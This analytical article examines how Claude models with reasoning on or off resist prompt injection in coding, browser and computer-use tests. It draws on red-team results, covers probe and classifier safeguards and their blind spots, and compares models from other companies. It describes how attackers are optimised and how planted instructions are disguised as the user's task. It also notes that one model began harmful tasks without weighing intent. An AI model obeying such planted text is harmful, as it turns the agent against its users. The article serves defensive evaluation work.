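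Anthropic describes the stronger coding test as a stress test, not a realistic threat. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for testing, whereas a real attacker usually wouldn't know the exact task or be able to make 200 attempts unnoticed.

However, Gray Swan trains its coding attacker against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new ones. As in Yin and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6, an attacker retrained against the thinking mode might do better. A fairer comparison would train one attacker against each mode, then test both attackers on both modes.

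### Why thinking might backfire in a browser

One possible reason for Opus 4.8's poor browser result is that the attacks were better suited to models with thinking on. Professional red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on the other models. If the red-teamers worked with thinking on and kept whatever succeeded, the collection would lean towards attacks that work in that mode.

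If the gap came from attacks being tuned to one mode, it should be largest for Opus 4.7, the model the attackers were targeting. Its rates were almost identical, at 40.0% with thinking and 41.1% without. Tuning is therefore a weak explanation for the gap in this test, though it could still explain gaps in others.

A second possibility is that thinking made Opus 4.8 better at carrying out the attacker's plan. The browser test counts an attack as successful only if a program confirms that it worked. A model that accepted a planted instruction but clicked the wrong button would pass, even though its self-check had failed. Thinking might help the model recover from the wrong click and complete the attack.

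Opus 4.8 could plausibly have this problem. In a separate test where users requested harmful computer tasks, Anthropic found it more willing to begin without examining the possible intent, and it refused 81.7% of the tasks, compared with 89.3% for Opus 4.7. A model with that tendency may reason mostly about how to do a task and very little about whether it should. Researchers could test this by counting how many attacks the model began to follow in each mode and how many it completed. If it began the same number in both modes but completed more with thinking on, greater competence would explain the gap.

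The people who wrote the browser attacks may also have been better than Shade at making an instruction look like part of the user's task, as Yin and colleagues' attacker learned to do. That could only be part of the explanation, though, because it wouldn't account for Opus 4.7 doing equally well in both modes.

Some reversals may be nothing more than noise. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks on agents that use tools, thinking raised the chance of a success within 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic couldn't see the scenarios or responses, so it couldn't investigate the cause, and its other tests of the model didn't show the same effect. The later results from Anthropic on 19 of the benchmark's scenarios went in both directions:

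| Claude model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Anthropic also wrote that thinking had made earlier models more robust, unlike Opus 4.6. That may be true on this benchmark, but it isn't true in general. In the same card, thinking more than doubled the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 on computer use, from 19.0% to 41.8%.

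### Safeguards outside the model

Most users don't use the bare model that these tests measure. Many of Anthropic's products add probes, which are small detectors that use the model's internal representations to check tool results for injections before the model acts on them. Auto mode, a stronger setting, also has a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

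The table shows the percentage of successful attempts before and after adding safeguards. All but the last browser row use probes or similar detectors.

| Model and test | On, before | On, after | Off, before | Off, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0 | 2.1 | 17.4 | 4.1 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.1 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.8, browser, first safeguards | 31.5 | 0.5 | 17.8 | 0.0 |
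| Opus 4.8, browser, newer safeguards | 31.5 | 0.08 | 17.8 | 0.08 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.9 | 18.2 | 84.9 | 17.0 |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.5 | 15.8 | 40.3 | 37.5 |

For Opus 4.8 in a browser, the safeguards mattered far more than the thinking mode. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* pointed out that the rate fell to 0.5% with safeguards, and to zero once thinking was off as well. Both figures match the card, but the last step is weak evidence against thinking. The 0.5% represents about six successful attempts in five environments. If thinking made no difference and each of those five environments was equally likely to fail in either mode, the chance of all five falling on the same side would be

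$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 6\%$

The gap then disappeared when Anthropic tested newer safeguards for its Sonnet 5 card. One of the 129 environments failed in each mode.

Safeguards worked much less well elsewhere. They hardly protected Sonnet 5 from the stronger coding attacker, and they did not significantly change how many scenarios the corresponding computer-use attacker broke for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 may have benefited little because the attacks that can fool it are subtler, and those are also harder for a probe to recognise. With thinking off, adding the probes changed Sonnet 5 from far more robust than Opus 5 to far less robust. Testing a model without its safeguards can therefore give the wrong idea of which complete system is safer.

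A detector can also block harmless material. When Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in real traffic fell by a factor of 15. Attackers' success rate with thinking off rose from 0.03% to 0.08%, a small increase that is worth accepting for an agent that interrupts legitimate work much less often.

### When another model answers

One safeguard makes some of the newest results hard to interpret. Some Claude models have classifiers that detect dangerous material about cyberattacks or biology. When a classifier flags something, an older model answers instead. Prompt injections in coding tasks often look like cyberattacks, so they can trigger the switch to the older model.

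In the first coding test of Fable 5.1, a safeguard against one kind of misuse passed requests to Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The headline rate of 9.26% therefore almost entirely reflects attacks on Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 might be less secure than the results on those 369 requests suggest, because the classifier filtered which requests reached it and may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Results were similar for the stronger attacker, which had no successes in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but the classifier had filtered those requests too.

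The switch also affects the comparison between thinking modes, because Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests in the first coding test. The rates of 2.7% and 3.6% therefore describe a mixture of two models. Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison because it answered all its own requests. With thinking on, it did slightly worse against the weaker attacker but much better against the stronger one.

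Switching to another model doesn't always make hijacking easier. On a separate benchmark that Gray Swan built from recent public competitions, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.06% of the time when another model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. But in the browser test, 16% of attempts went to an older model, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

### How much is due to training?

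Training can change a model's vulnerability more than turning thinking on or off does. With thinking on and no outside safeguards, the success rate of browser attacks fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Turning off thinking in Opus 4.8 lowered it only to 17.8%. The improvement between models is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the attacks came from work on the older Opus 4.7 and nobody had adapted them to Opus 5.

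A newer model isn't always safer. With thinking on, attacks in coding succeeded three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. Anthropic still considers Opus 4.8 a better compromise because it is less likely to mistake harmless text for an injection. Such a change in training can easily outweigh the effect of thinking.

For some models, customers can't choose the mode. Fable 5.1's API doesn't allow anyone to turn thinking off, so Anthropic tested the model only with thinking on. Developers using it can still choose what the agent has access to and which outside safeguards to use.

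### Comparisons beyond Claude

There are few comparable results for other companies' models. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and reports a robustness score. Yin and colleagues came closer by testing GPT-5.6-Terra at different levels of reasoning effort, but they didn't switch reasoning off.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark includes models from several companies, but all of them used extended thinking. Anthropic reported that the chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a later version with more attacks, Anthropic reported 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. The rates differ widely even though all the models were thinking, so having a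 thinking mode clearly doesn't make a model secure. These results don't show how GPT or Gemini models would perform with thinking switched off.

In June 2025, Krishna and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models across several kinds of attack. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% of the time against the others. Results varied widely by kind of attack, with reasoning models doing better against some and worse against others, so a different mix of attacks could have reversed the three-point gap. Differences in training could also explain a gap of that size.

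The 2026 SecFid study found that more reasoning effort made models less likely to obey planted text but hardly changed whether they handled that text correctly as data. Attack success rates don't measure the second result. Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate the stationery shop's newsletter, including the line that tells AI systems to file it under "today". The assistant should translate that line without obeying it. Leaving the line out would count as a successful defence in an ordinary injection test, but the user would have an incomplete translation and might never learn that the shop had tried to influence the assistant.
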